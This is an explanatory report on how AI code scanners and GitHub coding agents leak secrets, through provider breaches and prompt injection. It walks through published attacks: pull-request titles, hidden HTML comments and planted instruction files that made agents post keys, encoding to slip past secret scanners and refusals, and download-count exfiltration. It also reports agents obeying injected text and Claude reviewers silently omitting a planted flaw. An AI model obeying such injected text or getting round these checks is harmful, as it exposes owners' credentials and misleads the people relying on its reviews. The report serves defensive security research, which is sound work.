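Deleting prompts protects them against theft from storage. On November 21, the inference provider Together AI disclosed a leak of prompts that it had sampled in June and July for software testing. *Together AI Says Its Own Coding Agent Leaked Customer Prompts* (Faisal, 2026) reports that one of the company's coding agents committed a credential to a public repository, and an outsider used it to download the samples. They included five decoys planted by security researchers. The outsider then tested secrets from the samples, according to TrustList's *Together AI says a leaked credential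 exposed stored prompt samples*. If Together AI had not kept the samples, the outsider could not have used the credential to download them.

Customers may not know that a company running the model for their vendor has their data. Ofonagoro (2026) reported in *Fireworks AI Breach Exposes Notion AI Chat Transcripts* that a break-in at the inference provider Fireworks AI exposed some users' conversations with the AI assistant in Notion, a note-taking app. A scanner's customers are in the same position if its vendor runs the model through another company. For this reason, Dragos advises customers to choose the provider themselves and avoid reseller marketplaces. It considers prompts least exposed when they go directly to the company that provides the service.

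### What OpenRouter changed

In *Data Processing Incidents on Inference Providers* (November 22, 2026), OpenRouter announced that it had removed three providers and notified all potentially affected customers. It also withdrew zero-data-retention (ZDR) status from 125 endpoints, each of which is one provider's access point for one model. Researchers had flagged some of the providers, and OpenRouter cut other endpoints as a precaution. It found no breach of its own systems.

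OpenRouter is also adapting the canary method to test providers continuously, and it is checking network paths for hidden forwarding. An endpoint that lost its ZDR status has to pass validation to get it back. These checks go further than accepting a provider's published policy, but customers will still have to trust OpenRouter, because it will run the checks itself.

By December 1, OpenRouter had not named the providers it removed. Dragos has not named the three that attackers breached, and neither company has confirmed that they are the same three. So a customer whose scanner used a router that summer can't check its route against a public list of these providers. Atlas Cloud, which resells MiniMax's models, stopped sending traffic to MiniMax and told users of three models to treat any secret they had submitted as exposed.

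### What a customer can check

Customers can use both methods themselves. If a scanner runs on the customer's own machine, recording traffic shows which files leave, where they go first, and whether the amount of data fits the task. The recording has to cover every program on the computer. cereblab at first measured only part of the traffic, saw less than 1 MB leave, and wrongly concluded that the large uploads had failed, when a separate process was sending them. The customer also has to repeat the recording, because a vendor can change what a program sends, either through an update or, as SpaceXAI did, from its server.

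Public source code makes verification easier. Arize judged Codex partly verifiable because its client is open source, and Claude Code partly verifiable through its traffic alone. It judged two other coding agents, Cursor and GitHub Copilot, not verifiable from outside.

A customer can't record the traffic to a hosted scanner, because the vendor fetches the code itself. The customer could still test for leaks with a canary, a fake key that triggers an alert when someone uses it. They could put a new one in a private repository that no colleague or CI job can read, then connect the repository to the scanner. If someone uses the key, it probably leaked from the code host, the scanner's vendor or a company the vendor relies on. The test would be weaker in an ordinary repository, where any employee or automated job with access could have used the key.

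| Question | Recording the traffic | Planting a canary |
|---|---|---|
| Which files leave the computer? | Yes, for local tools | No |
| Which company receives them first? | Yes, for local tools | No |
| Does someone further along the route read them? | No | Only if the reader uses the secret |
| Does the provider keep them after answering? | No | Only if someone uses the secret later |
| Does the provider train on them? | No | No |
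| Has the provider deleted old copies? | No | No |

An unused canary key is weak evidence that nothing leaked. Someone who copies the source code and ignores the keys sets off no alarm, so Dragos probably missed some leaks. Its results also don't show how likely a typical request is to leak, because the team spread its prompts over many services and the largest theft took place in a few short windows at one provider. For assurance about training and deletion, a customer has only the provider's contract and any audit the provider agrees to.

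## How can text in a repository make a scanner give up secrets?

An outsider can use prompt injection to make a scanner's model publish secrets it can access. In April 2026, security researcher Aonan Guan disclosed an attack that did this to Claude Code Security Review, Anthropic's pull-request reviewer for GitHub, using only the title of a pull request.

### Why a model can't separate code from instructions

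A scanner's prompt is a single text containing the vendor's instructions, such as an order to look for vulnerabilities, along with the code change and anything else the tool has collected. The model breaks this text into tokens and repeatedly predicts the next one. Nothing in this process treats data differently from instructions, as David C explains in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection* (UK National Cyber Security Centre, December 2025). If a code comment reads like an order, the model may act on it as if the vendor had written it.

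Databases have a similar weakness, SQL injection, which programmers know how to prevent. The program sends the database a command with a blank in it and supplies the outsider's text separately, so the database never treats that text as a command. Nobody has found an equivalent for language models. Vendors can put labels around untrusted text and train models to give priority to the instructions outside them. David C thinks such measures make attacks harder but may never stop prompt injection completely. The labels are more text in the same prompt. According to *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026), they are useful engineering practice but not a hard security boundary.

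Scanners have an extra difficulty because programmers fill repositories with instructions to each other. A programmer may leave a comment warning colleagues to call a function only after a login check, or write down the steps for building the program. The model needs this text to work out what the code should do, so a scanner that ignored every instruction in the repository would miss vulnerabilities.

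Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, set out to prove that current models can't be made completely safe. A model converts each token into a list of numbers, and it uses the same conversion for trusted and untrusted text. The word "delete" therefore starts out as the same numbers in the vendor's instructions and in an attacker's comment. Suppose that someone tries to tell from the numbers alone which source a piece of text came from, and that both sources are equally common. The best possible method is wrong with probability

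½ × (1 − TV)

where TV, the total variation distance, measures how different the two kinds of text look inside the model. It is 0 if they look identical and 1 if they never overlap. At a TV of 0.9, even the best method is wrong 5% of the time, and only at exactly 1 does it make no mistakes.

The overlap is certain for single tokens, but the proof only assumes some overlap deeper in the model, where the numbers also reflect a token's position and surroundings. Training might push the two kinds of text so far apart there that errors become rare. The proof also defines security narrowly, so that a model fails if its decisions about using tools change when an attacker re-encodes a text without changing its meaning. A model that obeyed every hidden command, however encoded, would pass. Pant and colleagues have therefore ruled out one kind of guarantee, but their theorem gives little idea of how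 often real attacks work. It also doesn't apply when a separate program outside the model decides which tools may run.

An outsider could mislead even a model that never followed outsiders' instructions. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) points out that an attacker's data can still end up in the details of a tool call. For example, a scanner trying to reproduce a vulnerability might read a server's address from a configuration file and connect to it, as the task requires. An outsider who wrote that file would control where the scanner connects.

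David C therefore advises developers to assume that an attacker can use whatever tools the model can use. The risk is small for a scanner with read access to one folder and no network connection, but much greater for one with a shell (a tool that runs any command on the machine), a model key and permission to post comments.

### Where an outsider can write

Anyone who can open a pull request controls its title, description, commit messages and the text in the files it changes, which may include code comments, documentation and configuration. In a public repository, strangers can usually also open issues and comment on existing ones.

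The tool pastes some of this text into the prompt before the model starts, and an agent collects more as it works by opening files and discussion threads, so leaving the title and description out of the prompt doesn't solve the problem. Daelman found in *PromptPwnd*, a report by the security company Aikido, that attackers could almost always obtain a powerful GitHub token from a Claude workflow that strangers could start, even when Claude fetched the hostile text itself.

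Attackers can hide instructions in HTML comments, which GitHub does not display in issues and descriptions. The model receives the raw text, including the comments. Microsoft's threat intelligence team found injection attempts hidden this way in public repositories. A project maintainer can read such an issue carefully, see a sensible request, and pass it to an agent without seeing the attacker's instructions.

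Making a repository private keeps strangers from opening issues and pull requests, but it doesn't remove text that outsiders have written. Many companies copy third-party libraries into their repositories, along with the comments and documentation, and a scanner that examines the whole codebase reads those too. Contractors and former employees may also have left text there. The published attacks mostly used titles, issues and comments, perhaps because researchers can test those most easily.

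### "Comment and Control", step by step

Guan worked with Zhengyu Liu and Gavin Zhong of Johns Hopkins University to test the attack on other companies' agents, then published it on April 15, 2026. Guan named it after "command and control", the term for the channel an attacker uses to direct hijacked computers. In this attack, the channel is GitHub. Claude Code Security Review is a GitHub Action, a ready-made component for GitHub's CI pipelines. According to Anthropic's *Automate security reviews with Claude Code*, it starts automatically on new pull requests and posts its findings as comments.

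ThreatCluster's *Comment And Control Prompt Injection Credential Theft* (2026), a copy of Guan's post, describes this sequence:

1. The attacker opens a pull request. The title contains text written to look as if the material under review has ended and new instructions have begun.
2. The action copies the title straight into the prompt without cleaning it.
3. Claude follows the instructions and runs commands. The action started Claude without a list of permitted or forbidden tools, so the shell is available.
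4. The commands list the programs running on the machine, along with their environment variables, which are named values that a program receives when it starts. CI jobs often store secrets there. The action had passed all its variables to Claude, so the output includes the Anthropic API key and the job's GitHub token.
5. Claude puts the output into its report as a "security finding". The action posts the report on the pull request, and the attacker reads it there.

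Most of this attack relies on the product's normal behavior. A reviewer has to read what the author of a pull request wrote and publish its findings. The attacker needs no server and no flaw in GitHub. But an agent doesn't need an unrestricted shell, or secrets within that shell's reach, to review a code change.

In Anthropic's sample setup, the stolen GitHub token can write to pull requests but can only read the code. The stolen API key works from any computer until its owner revokes it. The same method would expose any other secrets the job holds, such as passwords for cloud services.

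Anthropic rated the vulnerability critical, at 9.4 out of 10 on the standard severity scale, and paid a bounty of $100. Its fix blocked the one command Guan had used to list running programs. Anthropic also stated, as it does in its guide, that the action "is not designed to be hardened against prompt injection", and added security advice to the documentation. It now tells users to review only trusted pull requests and to require a maintainer's approval before workflows run for outside contributors. Approval would help against instructions in a title, which a maintainer can see, but much less against instructions in an invisible note.

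The fix is weak because there are other ways to read the same variables. Guan told SecurityWeek (*Claude Code, Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot Agents Vulnerable to Prompt Injection*) that the attack would still work in principle with different instructions, because the agent kept its broad access to tools. Guan did not attempt a full bypass after the fix, however.

The researchers also opened an issue and added a series of comments that led Google's Gemini CLI Action, an agent that handles issues, to post its own API key in a public reply. Google paid $1,337 and added warnings to the agent's instructions. Guan objected that the agent still had the same tools, SecurityWeek reported.

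### Which jobs an outsider can start

The attack works only if a job reads an outsider's text while it has access to secrets. By default, GitHub prevents this in the most common case, a pull request from a fork. GitHub's *Securely using pull_request_target* and *Compromised runners* explain that a job's access to secrets depends on the event that starts it.

| Event that starts the job | Who can cause it in a public repository | Does the job get secrets? |
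|---|---|---|
| `pull_request`, from a fork | Anyone | No, and its GitHub token is read-only |
| `pull_request`, from a branch in the repository | People with write access | Yes |
| `pull_request_target` | Anyone | Yes |
| `issues` or `issue_comment` | Usually anyone | Yes |

Anthropic's sample setup for Claude Code Security Review uses the `pull_request` event. When a stranger sends a pull request from a fork, the job doesn't receive the model key, so there is no key to steal and the review can't run. The attack works only if the attacker can push a branch to the repository or the owner has chosen an event that supplies secrets. Guan acknowledged this limit and noted that some repositories do use the riskier settings. The severity score applies when one of these conditions holds, so it overstates the risk to a repository that follows the sample.

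GitHub's default setting stops the reviewer from running on pull requests from strangers, the ones that most need a security review, so owners have a reason to change it. They can use `pull_request_target`, which lets the reviewer run by giving the job the repository's own secrets.

GitHub wrote its guidance for that event with ordinary programs in mind. It warns that the danger comes from running the stranger's code, and tells owners to make sure the job only inspects the code as data. That is good advice for a rule-based scanner, which can read hostile text without acting on it, but it isn't enough for an agent with a shell. In Comment and Control, the job didn't need to run any code from the pull request, because it was enough for the agent to read the title.

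GitHub (2026) tightened its defaults in June 2026 with a new version of its standard tool for copying code into a job. The new version blocks common ways of fetching a stranger's code in a `pull_request_target` workflow. It would not have stopped the title, which arrives with the event and doesn't have to be fetched. A broader change, scheduled for December 2, blocks `pull_request_target` in public repositories whose owners have not set a policy of their own. It doesn't apply to private repositories or to jobs that start when someone opens an issue or posts a comment.

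By default, Claude's general-purpose GitHub action and OpenAI's Codex action run only for people with write access to the repository, but each has a setting that lets anyone start it. Daelman considers this setting extremely dangerous in Claude's action. An attack on Codex would also require the owner to have loosened a second setting, which by default limits what the agent can do on the machine.

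These checks have failed too. GMO Flatt Security, a security company, found that one mode of Claude's action did not verify that a human account had started it, so an attacker could get past the permission check. The company used Anthropic's own workflow for sorting issues as its example. *Critical Flaws Found in Anthropic, Google, and OpenAI Coding Agents* (Underhill, 2026) reports that researchers from the security company Novee attacked agents from all three vendors with a single untrusted issue. They found the flaws in the vendors' own repositories, which were running default configurations. Careful settings clearly reduce the risk, but a customer who relies on a permission check also relies on the vendor to have written it correctly.

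Checking who started a job also doesn't establish who wrote the text the model reads. When a maintainer asks an agent to look at a stranger's issue, the job starts with the maintainer's authority even though the model is reading text the stranger wrote.

### How the secrets leave

An attacker who has steered the model still has to get the secret out. In the published cases, this was often easy because the agent could already write somewhere the attacker could read.

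| Way out | Agent in which researchers found it | Who can collect the secret |
|---|---|---|
| Review comment | Claude Code Security Review | Anyone who can see the pull request |
| Reply to an issue, or the issue's own text | Gemini CLI | Anyone who can see the issue |
| Job log | Claude Code Security Review | Anyone who can open the log |
| File in a commit | GitHub Copilot | Anyone who can see the pull request |
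| Page on an approved domain | Claude Code | Whoever controls the page |
| Request to an outside server | Claude's GitHub action, if the workflow allows it | Whoever runs the server |

Job logs are the least conspicuous place on GitHub for secrets to leak. People rarely read the log of a job that succeeded, and nothing has to appear on the pull request. Microsoft points out that the workflow file in a public repository is public, so an attacker can look up which tools the agent has and whether its full output goes into the log, and plan in advance how to get the secrets out.

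Aikido's PromptPwnd research shows that an agent can leak secrets even if it cannot run arbitrary commands. Daelman tested the workflow that Google used to sort issues in the Gemini CLI repository. The agent could run only a short list of approved commands, for printing text and for viewing, commenting on and editing issues. The job held a Gemini key, a Google Cloud token and a GitHub token. Daelman's text made the agent replace the body of the issue with the Gemini key and the GitHub token. The test ran in a private copy with harmless credentials, and Google fixed the workflow within four days of the report.

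Even an agent with few tools can therefore leak secrets if one of those tools can post publicly. It is reasonable to let an agent that sorts issues edit them, and a pull-request reviewer almost has to be able to comment. Daelman recommends not letting such agents write to issues or pull requests at all. That is difficult for a reviewer, although a separate job can post its comments, as in OpenAI's example. Aikido found the same pattern in at least five Fortune 500 companies.

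Attackers can also use text in a repository to try to plant malicious code. Microsoft found an issue, disguised as a request for a diagnostic feature, that gave a bot step-by-step instructions to add hidden code to a project's documentation and open a pull request. If a maintainer had merged it, the page would have stolen login tokens from its visitors. The project was a copy of a well-known one, and Microsoft believes the issue's author was testing what worked.

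### Three filters that Copilot's attackers got around

GitHub had anticipated this kind of theft in Copilot Agent, which writes pull requests to resolve issues, and had added three automated protections. An environment filter removed sensitive variables, a secret scanner checked commits for credentials, and a firewall limited the agent's network connections to approved domains. Guan bypassed all three in one attack.

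The attacker's issue contained a visible, innocent request and further instructions in an invisible note. For the attack to work, a maintainer who didn't know about the hidden instructions had to assign the issue to Copilot.

The environment filter failed because it removed the secrets only from the shell in which Copilot ran commands. The main program that had launched the shell still had them, as did a helper program that supplied Copilot with extra tools. All three ran on the same machine with no barrier between them, so the shell could read the other programs' environment variables.

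The secret scanner searched each commit for the patterns that GitHub's tokens begin with. The injected instructions had Copilot convert the text to another standard encoding before saving it, so the file held the same information but none of the patterns. Pattern matching works well against accidents, because a developer who commits a password by mistake doesn't disguise it first. But an attacker can choose any reversible disguise, and the model will do the conversion.

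The firewall checked where data was going, and it allowed connections to GitHub because Copilot can't deliver its work without them. Copilot committed the file to a pull request in the normal way, and the attacker downloaded it and reversed the encoding. The 158 KB file contained four credentials.

GitHub at first closed the report as a known issue that it could not reproduce. Guan replied with evidence from Copilot's program that GitHub had intended the filter to prevent this exposure. GitHub then reopened the report and paid $500. It called the exposure a known architectural limitation and said it was exploring further restrictions.

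### A file reader outside the sandbox

Microsoft's case, published in June 2026, concerns Claude's general-purpose GitHub action, which teams also use to review pull requests. To address the problem that defeated Copilot's first filter, Anthropic had the action run shell commands in a sandbox and remove secrets from their environment when outsiders could start the job. The researchers kept this protection on during their tests.

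Claude could also open files with a separate tool, which Anthropic had not sandboxed. The tool ran inside the main program, whose environment still contained the API key. Linux lets a program read its own environment variables as a file, so a tool that only reads files could reach the key. An owner who gave the agent no shell, thinking that reading was harmless, would still have been exposed.

The researchers expected Claude to refuse to print an obvious key, so they presented the task as a compliance review and told Claude to alter the key in a way they could later undo. The alteration got the key past both Claude's caution and GitHub's secret scanner, because both depended on the string looking like a key.

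Microsoft reported the flaw on April 29, and Anthropic fixed it in Claude Code 2.1.128 on May 5 by preventing the file reader from opening the sensitive files. This closes the route, but like the fix for Comment and Control, it blocks only listed items and leaves the key in the program's environment. The researchers' method is also a warning for defenders, because an AI model found nothing useful when it probed the running action for an hour. The researchers found the gap once they gave the model the action's code and directed its work.

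### An approved domain that passes messages

Claude Code can fetch web pages and normally asks the user before visiting a new site. Anthropic had approved some sites in advance, including Hugging Face, where people publish AI models. Anyone can create a Hugging Face account and publish files there, so being well known doesn't make the site safe to approve.

The flaw is listed as CVE-2026-54316 in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities. The entry, MITRE's *Claude Code* (2026), links to Anthropic's advisory on GitHub and explains that the approval covered every page on the domain, including an attacker's. Claude fetched these pages without asking, even when the user had restricted it to a list of permitted tools.

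Fetching a page can send data out as well as bring it in. Hugging Face counts how many times people download each file. An attacker could publish a set of files there and inject text that made Claude download particular ones depending on the contents of a secret, then work out the secret from the download counts. A filter that searched outgoing requests for keys would have found nothing, because Claude would never have sent the secret as text. The method could leak anything Claude could read, including source code, but it is probably slow and better suited to a key than to a repository.

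The entry gives a severity of 6.0 out of 10. GitLab's *CVE-2026-54316* (2026), which reproduces the advisory and credits Novee with the discovery, gives 6.5 under an older version of the scoring system. The score is lower because the attacker must get Claude to read their text, but that is a weak obstacle for a tool that reads pull requests. The flaw affected Claude Code from version 0.2.54 until version 2.1.163 fixed it. When the entry appeared on June 23, the US cybersecurity agency CISA recorded no known exploitation. Claude Code updates itself by default, but a CI job pinned to an older version stays vulnerable until someone changes it.

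## How often do such injections succeed, and who is attempting them?

Guan's attack showed that a pull-request title can make an AI security reviewer publish its own keys, but not how many real pipelines an outsider could reach or whether anyone is attempting such attacks. Other researchers have measured both, mostly on general coding agents that review pull requests or sort issues.

### Getting past the permission checks

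In *The (In)security Landscape of AI-Powered GitHub Actions (Part 2/2)*, the cloud security company Wiz examined the most popular AI components for GitHub's CI pipelines and found Anthropic's Claude Code Action in more than 12,000 public workflows and Google's Gemini CLI Action in more than 1,000. *GitInject* (Isbarov, Suleymanov and colleagues, 2026) reports a later GitHub code search, from September 2026, that returned about 30,300 workflow files mentioning Claude's action, 2,200 mentioning OpenAI's Codex action and 1,600 mentioning Gemini's.

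Owners who use the Claude or Codex action can exempt bots from its write-access check. Wiz found that the check for bots looked only at the account's name. If an owner exempted all bots, an attacker could register a new GitHub App and use it to open an issue that the action would accept. If an owner exempted one bot by name, an attacker could register that name if it was unclaimed. Many projects exempt Dependabot, GitHub's bot for updating libraries. An attacker could prompt Dependabot to act on the attacker's own pull request, and GitHub would then record Dependabot as having started the job.

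All of these routes work only if the owner has changed a setting. OpenAI has since replaced its setting with a more precise one and stopped trusting Dependabot automatically. Anthropic changed its documentation to explain that allowed bots don't need write access, so owners of Claude workflows still have to avoid the risky settings themselves.

According to Wiz, several dedicated reviewers have no permission check, including Anthropic's Claude Code Security Review and the pull-request reviewers from CodeRabbit and Qodo. Their users rely entirely on choosing a trigger event that outsiders can't use to reach secrets. Wiz found risky configurations in repositories with more than 200,000 stars (users' bookmarks) in total, but one can't infer from that figure what share of workflows is exposed.

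Wiz also found that models usually refuse to reveal an obvious API key but can expose credentials in ordinary files, where jobs that log in to a cloud service often save them. When Wiz opened an issue asking for an inventory of the project's files, Gemini printed such a file in the job log. Claude recognized the secret only after opening the file, and with detailed logging turned on, the contents were already in the log.

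### Live tests of 23 combinations

Isbarov and colleagues built GitInject to run attacks on real GitHub pipelines. It creates a temporary public repository, installs an AI workflow, submits the attack, and checks the result through GitHub's interface. The researchers tested five workflows that used agents from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Cline, the maker of an open-source coding agent. Their attacker could open pull requests and issues and post comments, but couldn't push code to the repository or read its secrets.

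Eleven attacks made 23 combinations of attack and workflow, 15 of which succeeded against at least one model. Attempts to steal credentials succeeded in 5 of 10 combinations, and attempts to mislead a review succeeded in 5 of 6. All four attempts to run up the owner's model bill succeeded.

The route an injection took mattered more than its wording. Projects can keep a file of standing instructions for coding agents, such as `CLAUDE.md` or `AGENTS.md`. When the pipeline copies a pull request to the test machine, it also copies the attacker's version of this file, and the agent loads it as if the owner had written it. Four of the five successful thefts used such a file. The fifth used the pull request's description, against GPT-4o mini, a small, old model. Six of the nine models refused every attempt at theft or deception in a description or an issue, but seven of the nine obeyed the instruction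 files.

To isolate the cause, the researchers asked three Gemini models for the same API key through both the description and the instruction file. Every attempt through the description failed, and every attempt through the instruction file succeeded.

The same route can keep an AI reviewer from reporting a vulnerability. One pull request added a login-protection module with a subtle flaw, along with an instruction file claiming that a separate team reviewed code of that kind. Two Claude models left the flaw out of their reviews in all five runs. Without the file, Claude reported it. An attacker who wants a vulnerability in the product may value this more than a stolen key, and a filter for secrets would not detect it.

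Of the newest models tested from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4 resisted the instruction files, but Gemini 3.1 Pro did not. All three companies have released newer models since, so the individual results may be out of date.

The counts probably overstate the danger to a repository with GitHub's default settings, which withhold the model key from pull requests opened from forks. The researchers avoided this restriction by switching Gemini's workflow to `pull_request_target`, so the results apply best to owners who have made a similar change to get automatic reviews of strangers' code.

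The researchers then tried defenses against the nine attacks that arrive through pull requests. They also gave the agent five ordinary review tasks to see how much useful work each defense prevented.

| Defense | Attacks that still worked | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9 of 9 | 5 of 5 |
| Don't save the GitHub token with the copied code | 6 of 9 | 5 of 5 |
| Restrict the agent's tools | 5 of 9 | 4 of 5 |
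| Remove Markdown files, including instruction files | 3 of 9 | 4 of 5 |
| The three measures above together | 2 of 9 | 4 of 5 |
| Run only for trusted authors | 0 of 9 | 4 of 5 |

The first measure takes only one line in the workflow, which stops GitHub's standard copying step from saving the job's token in a settings file next to the code, where the agent can read it. The author filter stops every attack in the set because they all come from outsiders, but it also ends automatic review for outsiders.

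### What the model makers publish

Model makers report the results of their own injection tests in system cards, the documents that accompany a new model. According to a summary of Anthropic's card for Claude Fable 5 by the agency Digital Applied (2026), attacks that adapt to the model's responses succeeded 0.41% of the time in coding tasks, compared with 2.09% for Claude Opus 4.8. Those figures date from June, and Anthropic has updated Fable twice since, most recently in November with *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). A review of the card for the version in between, *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, notes a further improvement in resisting instructions hidden in outside content.

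TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that the model's failure rate was low when the attacker typed into the chat and higher when the text came through tools or external content. Attacks on scanners also arrive through tools or external content.

Success rates can vary greatly with the setting. VentureBeat reported that Claude Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment. When the model operated a graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and by the 200th attempt the rate had reached 78.6%, or 57.1% with safeguards on. VentureBeat's report on the Opus 4.8 card noted that OpenAI had tested GPT-5.5 on one type of connection with attacks it already knew. Because Anthropic and OpenAI measure success differently, customers can't use these figures to rank their models.

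A customer also cannot assume that a laboratory figure holds in its own pipeline. Isbarov and colleagues reran their attacks in three simulated benchmarks. Of the 14 attacks that had worked on real GitHub machines, AgentDojo marked 10 as failures and the other two benchmarks marked all 14 as failures. The simulations had no saved GitHub token to steal, so an attack failed even when the model obeyed the attacker.

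Success rates are much higher when the attacker asks for something that looks like ordinary work. *Adversarial Bug Reports as a Security Risk in Language Model-Based Automated Program Repair* (Przymus, Happe and Cito, 2026) tested 51 misleading bug reports on an automated repair tool, and 90% led to the change the attacker wanted. Some asked the tool to undo an earlier security fix because it was supposedly breaking the application. The best filter for incoming reports stopped 47%. *Hidden in the Comments* (Munir, Quinzan and Roberts, 2026) tested ten small open-weight models, which wrote vulnerable code in 77% to 92% of cases when a comment included an instruction to do so, compared with 2% to 5% on ordinary tasks. These results matter for scanners that also write patches, but neither study tested the theft of secrets, and *Hidden in the Comments* didn't test the leading commercial models.

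### Why a low rate is not enough

An attacker who fails can try again. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p* and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of *n* attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, an attacker who makes 100 independent attempts has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰).

Real attempts aren't independent. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports the security company Gray Swan's measurements of this on the older Claude Opus 4.5. The middle column applies the formula to the rate for a single attempt.

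| Attempts | Expected if independent | Measured |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| 10 | 38% | 33.6% |
| 100 | 99% | 63% |

Some targets probably fall early and others resist almost everything, so later attempts add less than the formula predicts. GitInject found an extreme case of this on GitHub, where each attack either worked in all five runs against a given model or failed in all five. Rewording the attacks didn't change the outcome in a check on Claude Sonnet 4.5, where all 20 paraphrases of the instruction-file attacks worked and all 20 paraphrases of the description attacks failed. However, five failures in five runs are consistent with a true success rate as high as 43%, by GitInject's calculation.

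An average success rate of 1% could mean that one setup in a hundred always falls for the attack and the rest never do. Repeating the attack on a single repository would then be pointless, but an attacker could try a hundred repositories instead. This would take little effort because thousands of projects use the same few actions.

Attackers can also learn from failed attempts, which makes later ones more likely to succeed. They can do much of this out of the target's sight by rebuilding the prompt from a project's public workflow file and practicing against the same model with their own account. GitInject includes a tool that does this, with each practice attempt taking under five seconds. The tool then makes one live attempt to confirm the result, so the maintainer would see only a single odd pull request.

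### Hidden instructions on GitHub

*Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?* (Nakibly and Babo, November 2026) is a census of real injection attempts. Nakibly and Babo collected about 142.7 million issues, pull requests and comments, including every public issue and pull request created from June to September. They looked for text hidden in HTML comments because a trial keyword search had mostly found people discussing prompt injection.

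About 4.9 million items contained hidden text. Two language models, one after the other, narrowed these to 13,141 whose text seemed aimed at an AI agent. In 60% of those, GitHub had merely copied the text from the project's own template. Nakibly and Babo reviewed the other 5,251 by hand and confirmed 2,281, or about 16 per million items overall.

Only 43 of these, or 2%, were attacks. About 15% were defensive, such as instructions for agents to leave a section for the human author. Another 16% steered what an agent wrote, often with a request that a team's AI reviewer answer in a particular language. The remaining two-thirds were projects' notes to their own agents. Jokes have no separate category and seem to be rare. The closest examples are traps, such as an instruction for any automated agent to add robot emojis to its pull request title.

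Of the 43 attacks, 19 were attempts to steal secrets, 16 to use the agent for the attacker's own purposes, and 8 to forge its verdict. One theft attempt targeted the Gemini CLI repository, whose issue-sorting workflow Daelman had tested months earlier. Instructions hidden in an ordinary-looking bug report told the project's agent to disguise its GitHub token and pass it to a later step in the job. The attacker named the agent's actual tool, which suggests they had read the workflow first.

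Seventeen attacks targeted agents that sort issues. Only two targeted agents that review code, but both sought secrets. The attackers favored prominent targets, with 19 attacks on projects of Microsoft, Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, GitHub or Elastic. The attackers' accounts that still existed had a median age of 2.8 years. Six attacks sent data to services that security researchers often use to prove that an attack works, so some attackers were probably researchers or bounty hunters. A real token is still exposed if one of them obtains it.

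The attacks stay online for a long time. On November 10, 34 of the 43 were still intact, and only one targeted project had removed the text. Closing an issue doesn't delete it, so any agent that reads old issues will also read the attack.

Nakibly and Babo replayed the 43 attacks against five models with imitation tools. Four models never followed the injected instructions, but GPT-5.6 Luna, a small and fast model, carried out all or part of eight attacks, including four of the 19 aimed at secrets. Teams tend to choose small models for jobs that run on every new issue. Resistance also had a drawback, since Claude Opus 5.5 returned no answer in 22 of the 43 runs. An attacker could exploit this if a pipeline treats a missing review as a pass. Stripping the HTML comments stopped every attack that had succeeded, and Wiz found that the Claude Code Action already strips them from the text it puts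 in its prompt.

The census excluded visible text, such as the title in Comment and Control, as well as instruction files, code and commit messages. The 19 attempts to steal secrets that it found are therefore a minimum.

### Confirmed theft

Almost all the successful thefts in the published research took place in tests. GitInject attacked only repositories owned by its research team, which also paid for the model use. Nakibly and Babo counted attempts on real projects, but their replay used imitation tools, so it can't establish whether any of the 19 attempts yielded a secret.

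Isbarov and colleagues cite one theft outside the laboratory. On February 17, 2026, someone published an unauthorized version of Cline's command-line tool on npm, the main public registry for JavaScript packages. The attack used prompt injection and cache poisoning (planting files in storage that CI jobs share) to steal credentials.

None of GitInject, the census or Wiz's survey describes a real theft through an AI security scanner. More thefts have probably occurred than are publicly known, because a theft through a job log is easy to miss, and a company that discovers one may replace the key without reporting the theft.

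## What happens when the scanning company itself is broken into?

The attacks described so far each expose the secrets of one repository or CI job. A hosted scanner has access to all of its customers' repositories, so an attacker who breaks into the vendor doesn't need to attack customers one by one. Researchers at the security company Kudelski Security broke into CodeRabbit and Qodo, two vendors of AI code reviewers, starting each time as ordinary users with their own repositories.

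### One key for every customer

A vendor uses the same private key for every customer that installs its GitHub App. To open a customer's repository, the vendor's server signs a request with this key, and GitHub replies with an installation token for that customer.

GitHub warns developers that an app's private key gives access to every account that has installed the app. Installation tokens expire after an hour, but the key works until someone at the vendor deletes it, so a thief who copies it can keep producing new tokens. GitHub calls the key an app's "single most valuable secret" and recommends storing it in a key vault, a service that signs requests without revealing the key. Developers can also keep the key in an environment variable, but then anyone who gets into that environment can read it.

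Customers have little chance of noticing a theft, because tokens made with a stolen key look the same as the app's own, according to GitGuardian research reported in *Hundreds of Leaked GitHub App Keys Still Authenticate* (Mascellino, 2026). Customers can't replace the key, because it belongs to the vendor. They can only uninstall the app or connect fewer repositories to it.

GitGuardian searched public code for such keys and found 4,802 that appeared next to an app's identifier. Of these, 474 still worked, and 72% of the affected apps could read private code. Most of the apps were small internal tools with a single installation, but one key gave access to about 300 organizations. It had leaked in January 2024, and the app's maintainer replaced it only after GitGuardian contacted them. Another key, for an abandoned testing tool, leaked in 2020 and still works, so former users who never uninstalled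 the app are still exposed.

### CodeRabbit's unprotected checker

CodeRabbit reviews pull requests with language models and also runs dozens of conventional code checkers on the changed files. One of them, RuboCop, checks Ruby code. A project's configuration file can name an extension for RuboCop to load, and RuboCop runs the extension's code when it loads it.

*How We Exploited CodeRabbit* (Amiet, 2025) describes how researchers ran their own program on CodeRabbit's server. CodeRabbit ran RuboCop, a Ruby code checker, with whatever RuboCop configuration file it found in the repository, so anyone who opened a pull request could choose a program for the server to run. Amiet signed up for a free trial, connected a private repository and opened a pull request containing a configuration file, a small program posing as an extension, and enough other Ruby code to trigger the checker. The program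 sent the server's environment variables to a machine the researchers controlled.

CodeRabbit normally ran its tools in a sandbox, but it ran RuboCop outside the sandbox, on a production server that held the service's own secrets. The stolen variables included several Anthropic and OpenAI keys, a GitLab access token, the company's database address and password, and the private key of its GitHub App.

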